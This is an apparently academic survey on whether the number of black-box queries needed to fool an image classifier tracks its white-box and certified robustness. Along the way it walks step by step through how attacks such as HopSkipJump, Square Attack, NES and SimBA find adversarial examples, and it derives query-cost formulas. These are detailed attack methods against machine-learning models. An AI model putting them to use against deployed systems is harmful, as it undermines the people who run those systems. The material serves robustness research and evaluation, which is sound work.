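# Does the number of queries needed to fool a model track its white-box and certified robustness?

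## What do query cost, white-box robustness and certified robustness each measure?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker can often make a classifier label a picture of a cat as a truck by slightly changing the colour values of many pixels, although a person sees no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

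Researchers measure a classifier's resistance to such changes in three ways. They can count the queries an outsider needs to make the model err, where each query means submitting one input and reading one answer. In white-box testing, they give an attacker the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and record how often the model is still right. They can also prove mathematically that no small change to a given input alters the label.

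The query count matters because access to a hosted model costs money. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) put the price of Google's image-labelling service at $1.50 per 1,000 queries and estimated that some attacks of the time might cost up to $150 per image. White-box tests avoid this cost but require access to the model's weights. It would therefore help to know how far a result on one measure carries over to the others, which depends on exactly how each measure is defined.

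### Budgets and distances

Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its correct label and δ for the change. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and the bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in L∞, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, which is usually harder.

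A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label, and the borders between them form its decision boundary. The boundary distance of x is the length of the shortest step across:

r(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

An input that the model already gets wrong has r(x) = 0 by convention. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and picks the label by its sign, so the L2 distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), the score is 8 and the length of w is 5, so the distance is 8/5 = 1.6. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) uses this formula as a starting point for thinking about deep networks. Deep networks have no such formula, so an attacker has to search for the boundary.

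Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs with r(x) > ε. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary accuracy.

### Searching with the weights and without them

White-box attacks mostly follow gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the budget and computes how each pixel affects the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It then takes a small step that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step went outside the budget, and repeats. AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with the query-based *Square Attack* (2019), and an input counts as robust only if all four fail on it. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, which is one reason it became the standard.

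A black-box query attack uses only the model's outputs. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the class scores. SimBA, from Guo and colleagues, is one of the simplest. The attacker picks a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, adds a small step in that direction, and keeps the step if the score of the correct class falls. If the score doesn't fall, the attacker tries subtracting the step. Each update takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, and because the directions are perpendicular, T updates of size s move the image by at most s√T in L2 distance.

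In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's predicted label. The attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) starts from an adversarial input, one that the model already labels differently from x, and uses its queries to move that input closer to x along the decision boundary.

Adversarial training defends a model by training it on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Certification, another kind of defence, proves that the prediction for a particular input cannot change within a given radius. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways to prove this, including exact solvers and abstract interpretation, which pushes a whole region of inputs through the network at once. In 2021 these methods did not scale to large models. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, does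 scale to larger models.

### Why the measures come in a fixed order

Let R(x) be the certified radius of a correctly classified input, and let d(x) be the smallest change with which some particular attack fooled the model, infinite if the attack found nothing. Then

R(x) < r(x) ≤ d(x).

The proof covers every change up to size R(x), so the nearest error lies farther out. The attack found one way across the boundary, which cannot be shorter than the shortest way. Counting the inputs for which each quantity clears the budget, and counting misclassified inputs as failures throughout, gives

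certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack.

Researchers want to know a model's true robustness, but they can't compute it exactly for realistic networks. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that exact computation for the usual norms is NP-hard even with a single layer. In practice, researchers use attacks to find an upper bound and proofs to find a lower bound.

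*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.0% under a one-step gradient attack and 48.3% under BIM, an iterated attack much like PGD. Under two score-based attacks with up to 20,000 queries each, its accuracy was 65.5% (NES) and 48.6% (NATTACK). These figures establish only that the network's true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 48.3%. Papers often report an attack's success rate instead, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the network to misclassify. For BIM that is (87.3 − 48.3) / 87.3, or about 45%. The success rate and the accuracy under attack don't add up to 100% here because the success rate excludes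 pictures the network misclassified before the attack.

An attack that uses only a model's output labels can succeed more often than a white-box attack, and so give a tighter bound on the model's robustness. On an adversarially trained model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, *HopSkipJumpAttack* reports 11.0% success after 50,000 label queries, against 7.4% for the white-box attack BIM at the same L∞ budget of 0.3. The gap can be much wider under gradient masking, where the model still has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attacker find them.

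No number of queries can fool a model inside a certified radius, because that region contains no adversarial examples. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the attacker has tried only finitely many of infinitely many points. Guo and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A version of SimBA restricted to low-frequency patterns had still not fooled the model on about 2.5% of pictures after 60,000 queries, while the version that changes single pixels succeeded on every picture. Ordinary accuracy is much easier to measure from outside, since it takes one query per test input. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) restates the standard result that around 1/η² inputs estimate accuracy to within η, so about 10,000 queries estimate it to within a percentage point.

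A certified radius also differs from an estimate of boundary distance. The CLEVER score, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates a lower bound on r(x) from the size of gradients sampled around x. On two ImageNet networks, the score was smaller than the distance at which attacks succeeded for more than 96% of inputs. A certified radius is proven, so it cannot exceed that distance for any input.

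### Queries, distance and success rate

The query cost Q(x, ε) is the number of queries a given attack makes before it finds an adversarial example within ε of x. It depends on the attack as well as the model, so a more efficient search lowers it without changing r(x). It also depends on ε, since an attacker who may make larger changes usually needs fewer queries. Guo and colleagues accordingly list three criteria for judging a black-box attack: how often it succeeds, how many queries it makes, and how large a change it needs.

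Let S(q, ε) be the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack fools with at most q queries and a change of at most ε. If the attacker keeps the best result so far, S never decreases as q or ε grows. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box access as the two ends of the range of q, arguing that an attacker with unlimited queries would learn the classifying function exactly.

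Published studies hold different variables fixed. Many fix ε and report the number of queries until success. *HopSkipJumpAttack* fixes the queries, at 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000, and plots success against distance. Others fix both and report a single accuracy. These measurements can rank models or attacks differently. Dong and colleagues compared two forms of adversarial training under white-box attack and found that TRADES had the higher accuracy at ε = 0.05 but the lower accuracy at ε = 0.15. *Square Attack* shows SimBA's success rate levelling off while its competitors are still improving, so comparisons at 200 and 10,000 queries can give different impressions.

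Definitions of success vary as well. *Back in Black* (2021) sorts attack papers by whether a successful attack had to cause misclassification, stay within a query limit, stay within a distance limit, or meet some combination of these conditions. It gives the example of Square Attack and ZO-ADMM, which have success rates of 92.2% and 100% on the same ImageNet network. Readers can't rank the two attacks by these rates without knowing what counted as success for each.

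### Inputs that the attack never fools

On some inputs, the attacker gives up before fooling the model. This gives only a lower limit on the number of queries needed, and statisticians call such data censored. Researchers have to decide how to handle these inputs, and their choice can reverse a study's result.

Suppose an attack is run against two models on the same ten inputs, with a fixed perturbation budget and a limit of 10,000 queries per input. Model B is more robust than model A on every input, because the attack either needs twice as many queries to fool B or doesn't fool it within the limit.

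| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 800 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Model B | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | never | never | never | never | never | never |

| Statistic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 40% |
| Mean queries over successes | 1,000 | 500 |
| Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 | 1,000 | 6,200 |
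| Median queries, failures counted as 10,000 | 550 | 10,000 |
| All queries spent, per success | 1,000 | 15,500 |

The mean over successful attacks halves as the model improves because it no longer includes the hard inputs. Counting each failure at the query limit ranks the models correctly, but the figures then depend heavily on the limit. Raising the limit to 20,000 increases model B's mean to 12,200 and its total queries per success to 30,500, with no change to the model. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports averages over successes in its main text and averages with failures set to 10,000 in its supplement, where it notes that the median is 10,000 whenever fewer than half the attacks succeed.

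Real figures show the same pattern. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) tested a score-based attack called AutoZOOM on ordinary and adversarially trained models, using 1,000 inputs and at most 4,000 queries per input. The first three rows below come from that paper. The last row is calculated, assuming every failed attempt used all 4,000 queries.

| | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, robust |
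|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 92.9% | 64.3% | 91.3% | 7.5% |
| Mean queries per input | 1,117 | 1,692 | 1,471 | 3,755 |
| All queries, per success | 1,203 | 2,632 | 1,610 | 50,102 |
| Mean over successes | about 900 | about 410 | about 1,230 | about 730 |

On MNIST, adversarial training increased the number of queries needed 31-fold, increased it 2.6-fold or reduced it by two fifths, depending on the measure. The comparison is flawed because the attacks on the ordinary models were targeted and those on the robust models were not. The easier goal may explain part of the drop in the last row. The same calculation for NES, the other attack in that study, also gives a lower mean query count over successful attacks for both robust models.

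The safest comparison uses the whole curve of success rate against number of queries. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) plots this curve as a cumulative distribution up to a limit of 5,000 queries. Inputs that the attack fails to fool within the limit keep the curve below 100% but don't distort the rest of it. In the invented example, model B's curve never rises above model A's. A study can also compare the queries needed to fool a given share of inputs, if the attack reaches that share on both models. In the example, the first 40% take up to 400 queries on model A and 800 on model B. Studies of decision-based attacks largely avoid the difficulty if they report distance after a fixed number of queries, because the attacker always has some adversarial input, however far it is from the original.

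### Comparing models, or comparing inputs

Query counts can be compared with the other measures across models or across inputs. To compare models, one takes a set of classifiers, summarizes the query counts for each, and checks whether ranking the classifiers by that summary gives the same order as ranking them by robust or certified accuracy. To compare inputs, one takes a single classifier and checks whether the inputs with large r(x) also have large Q(x, ε). Agreement across models does not imply agreement across inputs, or vice versa. For example, adversarial training might raise both distances and query counts overall, while within each model the inputs that need the most queries are not especially far from the boundary.

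Most of the evidence compares models. Some work studies single inputs, but almost none of it reports the correlation needed here, between boundary distance and number of queries.

The strongest figures come from Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, who attacked a system that detects pedestrians in street scenes. For each picture, they estimated the boundary distance from the gradient and curvature at the unaltered image, then counted the steps until at least one person disappeared from the output. Spearman correlations between the two, which compare rank orders and equal 1 when the orders agree completely, were about 0.98 and 0.92 on two datasets for PGD. For TOG, another gradient attack, they were about 0.61 and 0.70. But both attacks are white-box, and the counts are of gradient steps, capped at 500. Part of the PGD result also follows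 almost automatically from the method, because an attack that moves by a small fixed step needs more steps to cover a longer distance. A query attacker first has to find which direction to move in, and that search uses most of the queries.

Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison on 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR-10 inputs. They plotted the CLEVER score against the running time of a white-box attack and found that inputs with higher scores took longer to attack, though they gave no coefficient.

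Two privacy studies come closer to real queries. Both concern membership inference, which means telling whether an input was in a model's training data, and both rely on the fact that the model's label tends to be harder to change for training inputs than for new ones. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, distances estimated from about 2,500 label queries per input identified members of a CIFAR-10 training set as well as white-box distances did. This supports using queries to measure distance, but the experimenters chose the number of queries, so that number could not vary with distance.

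Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, did let the count vary. They plotted boundary distance against SimBA iterations for a CIFAR-10 network, again without reporting a correlation coefficient, and argued that the count holds information about membership that the distance lacks. Their results support this only in some cases. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, label-only attacks on the CIFAR-10 network scored 73.1 with iteration counts and 72.8 with distances, which is no real difference. With PGD on a CIFAR-100 network, the scores were 96.1 with iteration counts and 88.4 with distances.

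*Hybrid Batch Attacks* provides the most direct evidence about query cost, as a by-product of studying which inputs an attacker should try first. It ran PGD on local substitute models, counted the steps each input took, and used the counts to predict which inputs would need few queries on a robust CIFAR-10 model that it could only query. After excluding inputs whose ready-made adversarial examples worked at once, finding ten more successes took 3,465 queries in the predicted order and 26,336 in random order. Ranking by the target model's own loss, which takes one query per input, reduced this to 1,248. Some of the saving comes from postponing inputs on which the attack would fail after using 4,000 queries each, so the ranking may be better at separating attackable inputs from the rest than at ordering the attackable ones by difficulty. On ImageNet, with an attack that started from the original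 images, ranking by loss was less useful. The first success took 32,490 queries on average, compared with 22,178 in random order, although the ranking needed fewer queries by the tenth success.

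## Why would a more robust model take more queries to fool?

When a model's decision boundary lies farther from an input, fewer of the changes within the perturbation budget cross it, so an attacker has to choose a change more precisely. An attacker who can't see the model's weights needs queries to do this. This section follows one attack to show how it uses its queries, then calculates how many are needed in a case simple enough to solve exactly.

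### HopSkipJump, step by step

The attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack* uses only the model's predicted labels. Suppose the model labels a picture x correctly, and the attacker wants the closest picture to x in L2 distance that gets any other label.

The attacker first needs a misclassified picture, however far it is from x. They can get one by blending x with random noise and raising the share of noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, they can start from any photograph of the target class.

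The attacker then runs a binary search along the straight line from that picture back to x. Each step queries the midpoint. If the model misclassifies it, the midpoint becomes the new far end of the line, and otherwise it becomes the near end. The search stops when the remaining piece is shorter than d^(−3/2) times the length of the original line, where d is the number of values in the picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so this takes 18 queries. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 values and takes 26. The attacker now has a misclassified point almost exactly on the decision boundary.

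To get closer to x, the attacker has to know which way the boundary faces, that is, the direction of its normal, the line perpendicular to it. The attacker makes B tiny random changes u₁, …, u_B to the boundary point and queries each one. Write φ = +1 if the label is wrong and φ = −1 if it is right. The estimate of the normal is the direction of

v = φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B.

Each random change has a part that points across the boundary and a part that runs along it. Multiplying each change by its φ makes the parts across the boundary point the same way, so they add up, while the parts along it mostly cancel. The first round uses 100 random changes, and round t uses 100√t. The published attack also subtracts the average φ from each φ, which makes the estimate less noisy when more of the changes land on one side of the boundary than the other.

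Finally, the attacker steps from the boundary point in the direction v, into the misclassified region. The step length starts at the current distance from x divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the model mislabels the new point. Another halving search towards x then finds a boundary point that is usually closer to x, and the next round begins. In the ImageNet tests in *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020), HopSkipJump completed 6 rounds with 1,000 queries and 42 rounds with 20,000.

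*HopSkipJumpAttack* proves that these steps converge if the attacker knows the true normal each time. If the steps shrink in proportion to t^(−q), for some q between ½ and 1, the angle between the normal and the line from x to the current point goes to zero. One minus the cosine of that angle is at most a constant times t^(q−1). At zero angle, no small move along the boundary brings the point closer to x. But another part of the boundary may be nearer, so the attack can settle at a distance greater than r(x).

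### Attacks that see the scores

A score-based attacker doesn't have to find the boundary first, because the scores change everywhere. The attacker can start at x and measure how the loss L responds to small changes. *Output Randomization* (2021) writes out the estimate used by NES, the score-based attack introduced earlier:

g = (1 / 2mσ) · Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

Here u₁, …, u_m are random directions and σ is a small length. Each direction requires two queries, one on either side of x. The bracket is large when the loss rises steeply along uᵢ, so the sum gives more weight to the steepest directions. The attacker then uses g in place of the true gradient in a PGD step, as *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes. Measuring every pixel value separately would take 2d queries per step, which is 6,144 for CIFAR-10 and 301,056 for ImageNet.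 NES uses far fewer queries to get a rough estimate of the gradient.

*Prior Convictions* (2018) treats black-box attacks as a problem of estimating gradients, and proves that a standard least-squares estimate is in a certain sense the best available to an attacker with no other information. Attackers usually have more information, because gradients at successive steps resemble each other, as do the gradient values of neighbouring pixels. Using both facts improved success rates and query efficiency two- to sixfold over earlier methods.

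*Square Attack* uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. Its L∞ version first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every colour by the full ε. In each later round, the attacker picks a square at a random position, sets each colour in it to ε above or below its original value, and queries the model with the result. If the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score has narrowed, the attacker keeps the square. The squares start at about 5% of the picture's area and shrink on a fixed schedule.

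On an ordinary ImageNet network with ε = 0.05, this took 73 queries on average and 11 at the median. Changing the same number of scattered pixels independently took 401 on average and 48 at the median, so the choice of pattern alone made a fivefold difference to the average. On another network, VGG-16, the opening stripes were enough for at least half the pictures, so the median was one query. At that budget, the model's boundary is so close that the attacker hardly has to search.

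### The flat-boundary case

Suppose the boundary near x is exactly flat and lies at distance r. The attacker has found a point on it and queries B probes around that point, seeing only labels. Each probe is a random change u with d independent standard normal components. The calculation excludes the halving searches, which add a few dozen queries.

The label gives the sign of u's component along the normal, so multiplying u by φ turns that component into its absolute value, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.8. The contributions from all B probes therefore point the same way and add up to about B√(2/π).

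The other d − 1 components of u run along the boundary and have no effect on the label. They add up like the steps of a random walk, so each component of the sum has a typical size of √B, and together they have length √(B(d − 1)). If θ is the angle between the estimated and the true normal, then

tan θ ≈ √(B(d − 1)) / (B√(2/π)) ≈ √(πd / 2B).

Now the attacker returns to x and moves in the estimated direction until the label changes, which is the move Rahmati and colleagues use in GeoDA. Heading straight for the boundary would take a distance r. Heading off at an angle θ takes r / cos θ, and since 1 / cos θ = √(1 + tan² θ), the adversarial example lies at a distance of about

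r · √(1 + πd / 2B).

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, give the same expression for the expected cosine. The attack succeeds if this distance is at most ε. Solving for B gives

B ≈ (πd / 2) / ((ε/r)² − 1).

The table applies this to different boundary distances. The last column repeats the calculation for an attacker who sees the scores, assuming the scores change linearly. That attacker learns the exact slope along each direction tried, whereas a label gives only the slope's sign. On average, q random, mutually perpendicular directions capture a fraction q/d of the gradient's squared length, so the attacker needs about d(r/ε)² directions.

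| r as a share of ε | Labels only, CIFAR-10 | Labels only, ImageNet | Scores, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49 | 2,400 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 78,800 | 770 |
| 0.9 | 20,600 | 1.0 million | 2,500 |
| 0.99 | 238,000 | 11.6 million | 3,000 |
| above 1 | none suffices | none suffices | none suffices |

A more robust model takes more queries to fool, but the number is not proportional to its boundary distance r. When r is a small fraction of the perturbation budget ε, doubling it roughly quadruples the number of queries a label-only attack needs. The number rises much faster as r approaches ε, because even a slight error in direction puts the boundary beyond the attacker's budget. At r = ε, no finite number of label-only queries is enough. Score-based attacks show a smaller increase. Between r = 0.5ε and r = 0.9ε, their query count rises about threefold, compared with 13-fold for label-only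 attacks.

By the same formula, an attacker with B probes fools exactly the inputs whose boundary distance is below ε / √(1 + πd/2B), so the attack measures robust accuracy at a perturbation budget smaller than ε. For CIFAR-10, that budget is 0.41ε with 1,000 probes and 0.82ε with 10,000. For ImageNet, it is only 0.20ε with 10,000 probes. This difference alone can make a query attack and a white-box test at ε rank two models differently. Dong and colleagues found two forms of adversarial training that swapped rank as the white-box perturbation budget grew. A query attack with a tight query limit would rank such models as a white-box test does at the smaller budget.

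Real attacks improve faster with more queries than the formula predicts. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 queries should shrink the adversarial change 2.2-fold on CIFAR-10 and 4.3-fold on ImageNet. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, the median distance on ordinary networks fell from 0.56 to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 (4.3-fold) and from 9.75 to 0.84 on ImageNet (about 12-fold). A likely reason is that the attack begins far from x, on a part of the boundary that faces a different direction from the part nearest x, so its early queries contribute little to the final direction. The formula is therefore a better guide to how the query count depends on r and d than to the count for a particular network.

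### What moves the count when the distance stays fixed

Dimension has the plainest effect, since B is proportional to d. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture and needs 49 times as many probes at the same r/ε. But the attacker can choose to search fewer dimensions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, draw the probes for a HopSkipJump-style attack from a smaller set of patterns, such as smooth ones without fine detail. If the set has n dimensions and contains a share ρ of the gradient's length, they prove that the expected cosine between the estimated and true directions is at most

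c · ρ · √(B/n),

where c lies between 2/π and 1. With 100 probes in the full ImageNet space the cosine is about 0.02, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the true normal. Picking the smaller set at random brings no gain, because ρ then shrinks along with √n. For a well-chosen set with a sixteenth of the dimensions, Li and colleagues measured ρ = 0.5. By their formula this doubles the cosine, which is worth as much as four times the probes, although the paper itself puts the new value at around 0.06.

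In the flat case, restricting the search increases the distance to the boundary along the best available direction from r to r/ρ, so the adversarial example lies at about (r/ρ)√(1 + πn/2B). With Li and colleagues' values, an ImageNet input at r = ε/10 needs about 620 probes instead of 2,400, but an input at r = ε/2 or beyond cannot be fooled without going back to the full space. Rahmati and colleagues' results fit this trade-off. Restricting their attack to smooth patterns cut the median change by 31% at 1,000 queries, from 11.76 to 8.16, but by only 5% at 20,000. The longer distance may also explain why the low-frequency version of SimBA never fooled some pictures that the pixel version did. Since ρ depends on the model's gradients, restricting the search can help more against one model than another, even if their boundary distances are the same.

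Curvature matters because the estimated normal holds only near the point where the attacker measured it. *HopSkipJumpAttack* bounds the resulting error. Let S be the best wrong score minus the correct score, let L now stand for the fastest rate at which the gradient of S changes, and let δ be the length of the probes. On average over many probes, the cosine between the estimated and true normals is then at least

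1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²).

The ratio L/‖∇S‖ limits how sharply the boundary can bend. The more sharply it bends, the shorter the probes need to be, so the attack makes δ proportional to 1/d.

In practice this bound seems far too conservative. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues lengthened the probes, by a factor of about 1,700 for a CIFAR-10-sized image, and found no significant change in how well HopSkipJump worked on ordinary networks. Random probes average over thousands of directions, so this result suggests that the boundary is nearly flat in most of them, though it could still bend sharply in a few.

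Rahmati and colleagues prove a convergence result that separates curvature from queries. They write κ for the boundary's curvature, the inverse of the radius of the largest ball that fits against it. If κr < 1 and the attacker has unlimited queries, the gap between the attack's distance and r shrinks by a constant factor λ < 1 per round. With N_t queries in round t, the gap after T rounds is at most

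λ^T (r₀ − r) + γ · Σ λ^(T−t) r_t / √N_t,

where r₀ is the distance at the start and r_t the distance in round t. The first term comes from curvature, and more rounds remove it. The second comes from imprecise normals, and only more queries remove it. Its constant γ grows roughly as √d, which matches the dependence on d/B in the flat case. The best plan is to spend more on each round than on the one before, by a factor of λ^(−2/3). With the value λ = 0.6 that the paper uses, each round gets about 40% more queries than the last.

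According to *CGBA* (2023), attacks that treat the decision boundary as flat, such as GeoDA, become less effective when it is strongly curved. In *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, Sun (2025) estimated that the boundary is less curved in adversarially trained and smoothed classifiers than in ordinary ones. This flatter boundary may be easier to search, even though its greater distance from the inputs may make these models harder to fool.

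Noisy labels also increase the number of queries needed. If each label is wrong with probability ν, the formula from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplies the number of queries by 1/(1 − 2ν)², which is about 1.23 when 5% of labels are wrong.

Flat score surfaces hinder only attacks that rely on scores. If a small change to the picture moves the scores by less than the rounding in the model's output, the bracketed terms in the NES formula are zero and the attacker learns nothing from them. This flatness does not affect a decision-based attack. For example, halving every score halves both L and ‖∇S‖ in the bound above but changes no labels.

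The convergence result in *Square Attack* shows how a flat surface can stall random search. It covers a variant of the attack that sets each pixel's sign independently, and it ignores the limit on the size of the change. After T rounds, the smallest expected gradient met along the way is at most

(2 / (γC̃√T)) · (total fall in the objective + γ²CL/2),

where γ here sets the step size, L again measures how fast the gradient changes, and C and C̃ depend on the patterns tried. For squares of a fixed size C̃ is proportional to 1/d, so keeping the bound constant takes a number of rounds that grows as d². That is a worst case, and the median of 11 queries on ImageNet shows how far practice can be from it. The more important limitation is that the theorem promises only a small gradient. On a flat surface the gradient is small from the start, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker never gets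 near an adversarial example.

### Distance and difficulty of search

These results split query cost into two parts. In the flat case, with noisy labels and a search over all d dimensions,

B ≈ [πd / 2(1 − 2ν)²] × [1 / ((ε/r)² − 1)].

The first bracket describes how hard it is to find the right direction. On a real network, it would also have to account for curvature and any shortcuts the gradients allow. A white-box attacker avoids this search by computing the normal from the weights, at least if the gradients are usable. The second bracket depends only on the boundary distance relative to the budget.

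Changes in the first bracket can easily outweigh modest differences in distance. Raising r from 0.5ε to 0.6ε increases the second bracket by 69%. A model with r = 0.5ε would take as many queries to fool as one with r = 0.6ε if about 12% of its labels were wrong, although a white-box attacker who could bypass the noise would need a smaller change to fool it.

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) give some evidence in *BlackboxBench* that distance to the decision boundary matters on real networks. They ran all their query attacks on one ImageNet network, sorted the pictures by the number of queries each took, and plotted slices through the decision regions around easy pictures (few queries) and hard ones (many queries). The hard pictures were well away from the boundary, while the easy ones were close to it or surrounded by fragments of other classes. The evidence consists of plots for a small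 selection of pictures, with no measured distances.

They also found that two newer models, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, took more queries per success than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and that the newer models' decision regions looked larger and less fragmented. A smoother boundary should by itself make the search easier, so the extra queries more likely reflect a greater distance to the boundary. The slices can't separate smoothness from distance, because a fragmented boundary also tends to be closer.

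The number of queries needed to fool each model should rank models in the same order as white-box robustness when the models differ mainly in how far their decision boundaries lie from the inputs, as an ordinary network and a strongly adversarially trained one probably do. The two rankings should differ among models with similar boundary distances, and wherever a defence changes the curvature of the boundary, the reliability of the model's answers, the shape of the score surface or the number of dimensions an attacker has to search.

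## Do adversarially trained models resist query attacks better?

Adversarially trained models resist query attacks much better than ordinary models. Among adversarially trained models, large differences in white-box robustness also show up under query attack, but small ones don't. Most of the evidence comes from *RobustBlack*, in which Djilani and colleagues ran 14 black-box attacks on ImageNet models and compared the results with AutoAttack's.

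### An ordinary network and a robust one

The first experiment used two ResNet-50 image classifiers, one trained normally and the other adversarially, so a difference in architecture couldn't explain the results. The attacks were untargeted and ran on 5,000 images with an L∞ budget of 4/255.

Two of the 14 attacks use only queries, at most 1,000 per image. One is Square, the score-based random search described earlier. The other is SignFlip, a decision-based attack that starts from a misclassified image. It repeatedly shrinks the difference between that image and the original, and flips the sign of randomly chosen parts of the difference, so that some pixels become darker instead of brighter.

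The remaining 12 attacks need a substitute model, a classifier that the attacker holds locally and hopes will resemble the target. In ten, the attacker builds an adversarial example on the substitute and sends it to the target without further queries. The other two, TREMBA and BASES, combine substitutes with queries. In TREMBA, the attacker uses substitutes to train a network that turns a short code into an image change, then searches over codes with the NES method, making about 4,000 queries per image. In BASES, the attacker runs PGD on a weighted group of substitutes, tries the result on the target, adjusts the weights and repeats for about 20 rounds.

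At the 4/255 budget, Square fooled the ordinary network on 79% of images and the robust one on 16%. The success rates of the substitute-based attacks fell further, from 89.56% to 3.56% for TREMBA and from 81.08% to 2.83% for BASES.

AutoAttack fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 43.84% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Square, limited to 1,000 queries, therefore missed an adversarial example within the perturbation budget on roughly 28% of the correctly classified images. About 56% resisted both attacks. More queries could help Square only on the 28%, plus any images where AutoAttack also missed an adversarial example.

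Djilani and colleagues tested larger query limits only for the two attacks that also use substitutes. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, doubling the limit raised success on the robust ResNet-50 from 13.76% to 14.05% for BASES and from 32.67% to 37.78% for TREMBA. The BASES result is weak evidence about how many queries are needed, because few of its queries reach the target. By the study's count, BASES makes 2,000 model calls per image, but nearly all go to the substitutes, so doubling its rounds adds only about 20 queries to the target. With 4,000 more queries, TREMBA fooled about one in 13 of the images it had failed on before. It can produce only the changes that its generator network allows, so it may exhaust the useful ones before it reaches the query limit.

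### Seven robust models compared

The second experiment covered nine models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives success rates for seven. The three ResNets had standard adversarial training. The other four are larger and also had pretraining, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging. All figures are for a perturbation budget of 4/255 except TREMBA's, which are for 16/255 with the doubled query limit.

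| Model | AutoAttack | Square | SignFlip | TREMBA (16/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 43.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 37.78% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 36.24% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% | 22.51% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% | 21.44% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 20.46% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 21.02% |

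AutoAttack and Square rank the seven models in the same order, but their agreement on the last four is weaker evidence because Square's results for those models span only 0.34 percentage points. That is about 14 of the roughly 4,000 images each model classifies correctly. Square's results also varied about as much between random seeds as between neighbouring models. AutoAttack separates Swin-L from ConvNeXt-L by about one image. A random ordering of the last four would match AutoAttack's one time in 24.

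The difference between the two groups is much more reliable. Square fooled the standard ResNets about twice as often as the heavily trained models, and ResNet-18 is clearly weaker than the other two ResNets under both attacks. The seven models therefore effectively fall into about three levels of robustness.

AutoAttack also includes Square, so the two columns partly measure the same thing. However, AutoAttack runs Square last, and only on images that have survived its three gradient attacks. Adversarially trained models usually have usable gradients, so Square adds few successes. As a rough check, subtracting Square's success rate from AutoAttack's for each model leaves 29.95%, 27.79%, 27.78%, 19.11%, 18.43%, 17.33% and 17.39%, in the order of the table. Only the last two models change places, and the gap between the groups remains. The subtraction isn't exact because AutoAttack allows Square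 5,000 queries instead of 1,000, so its rate may include some further successes by Square.

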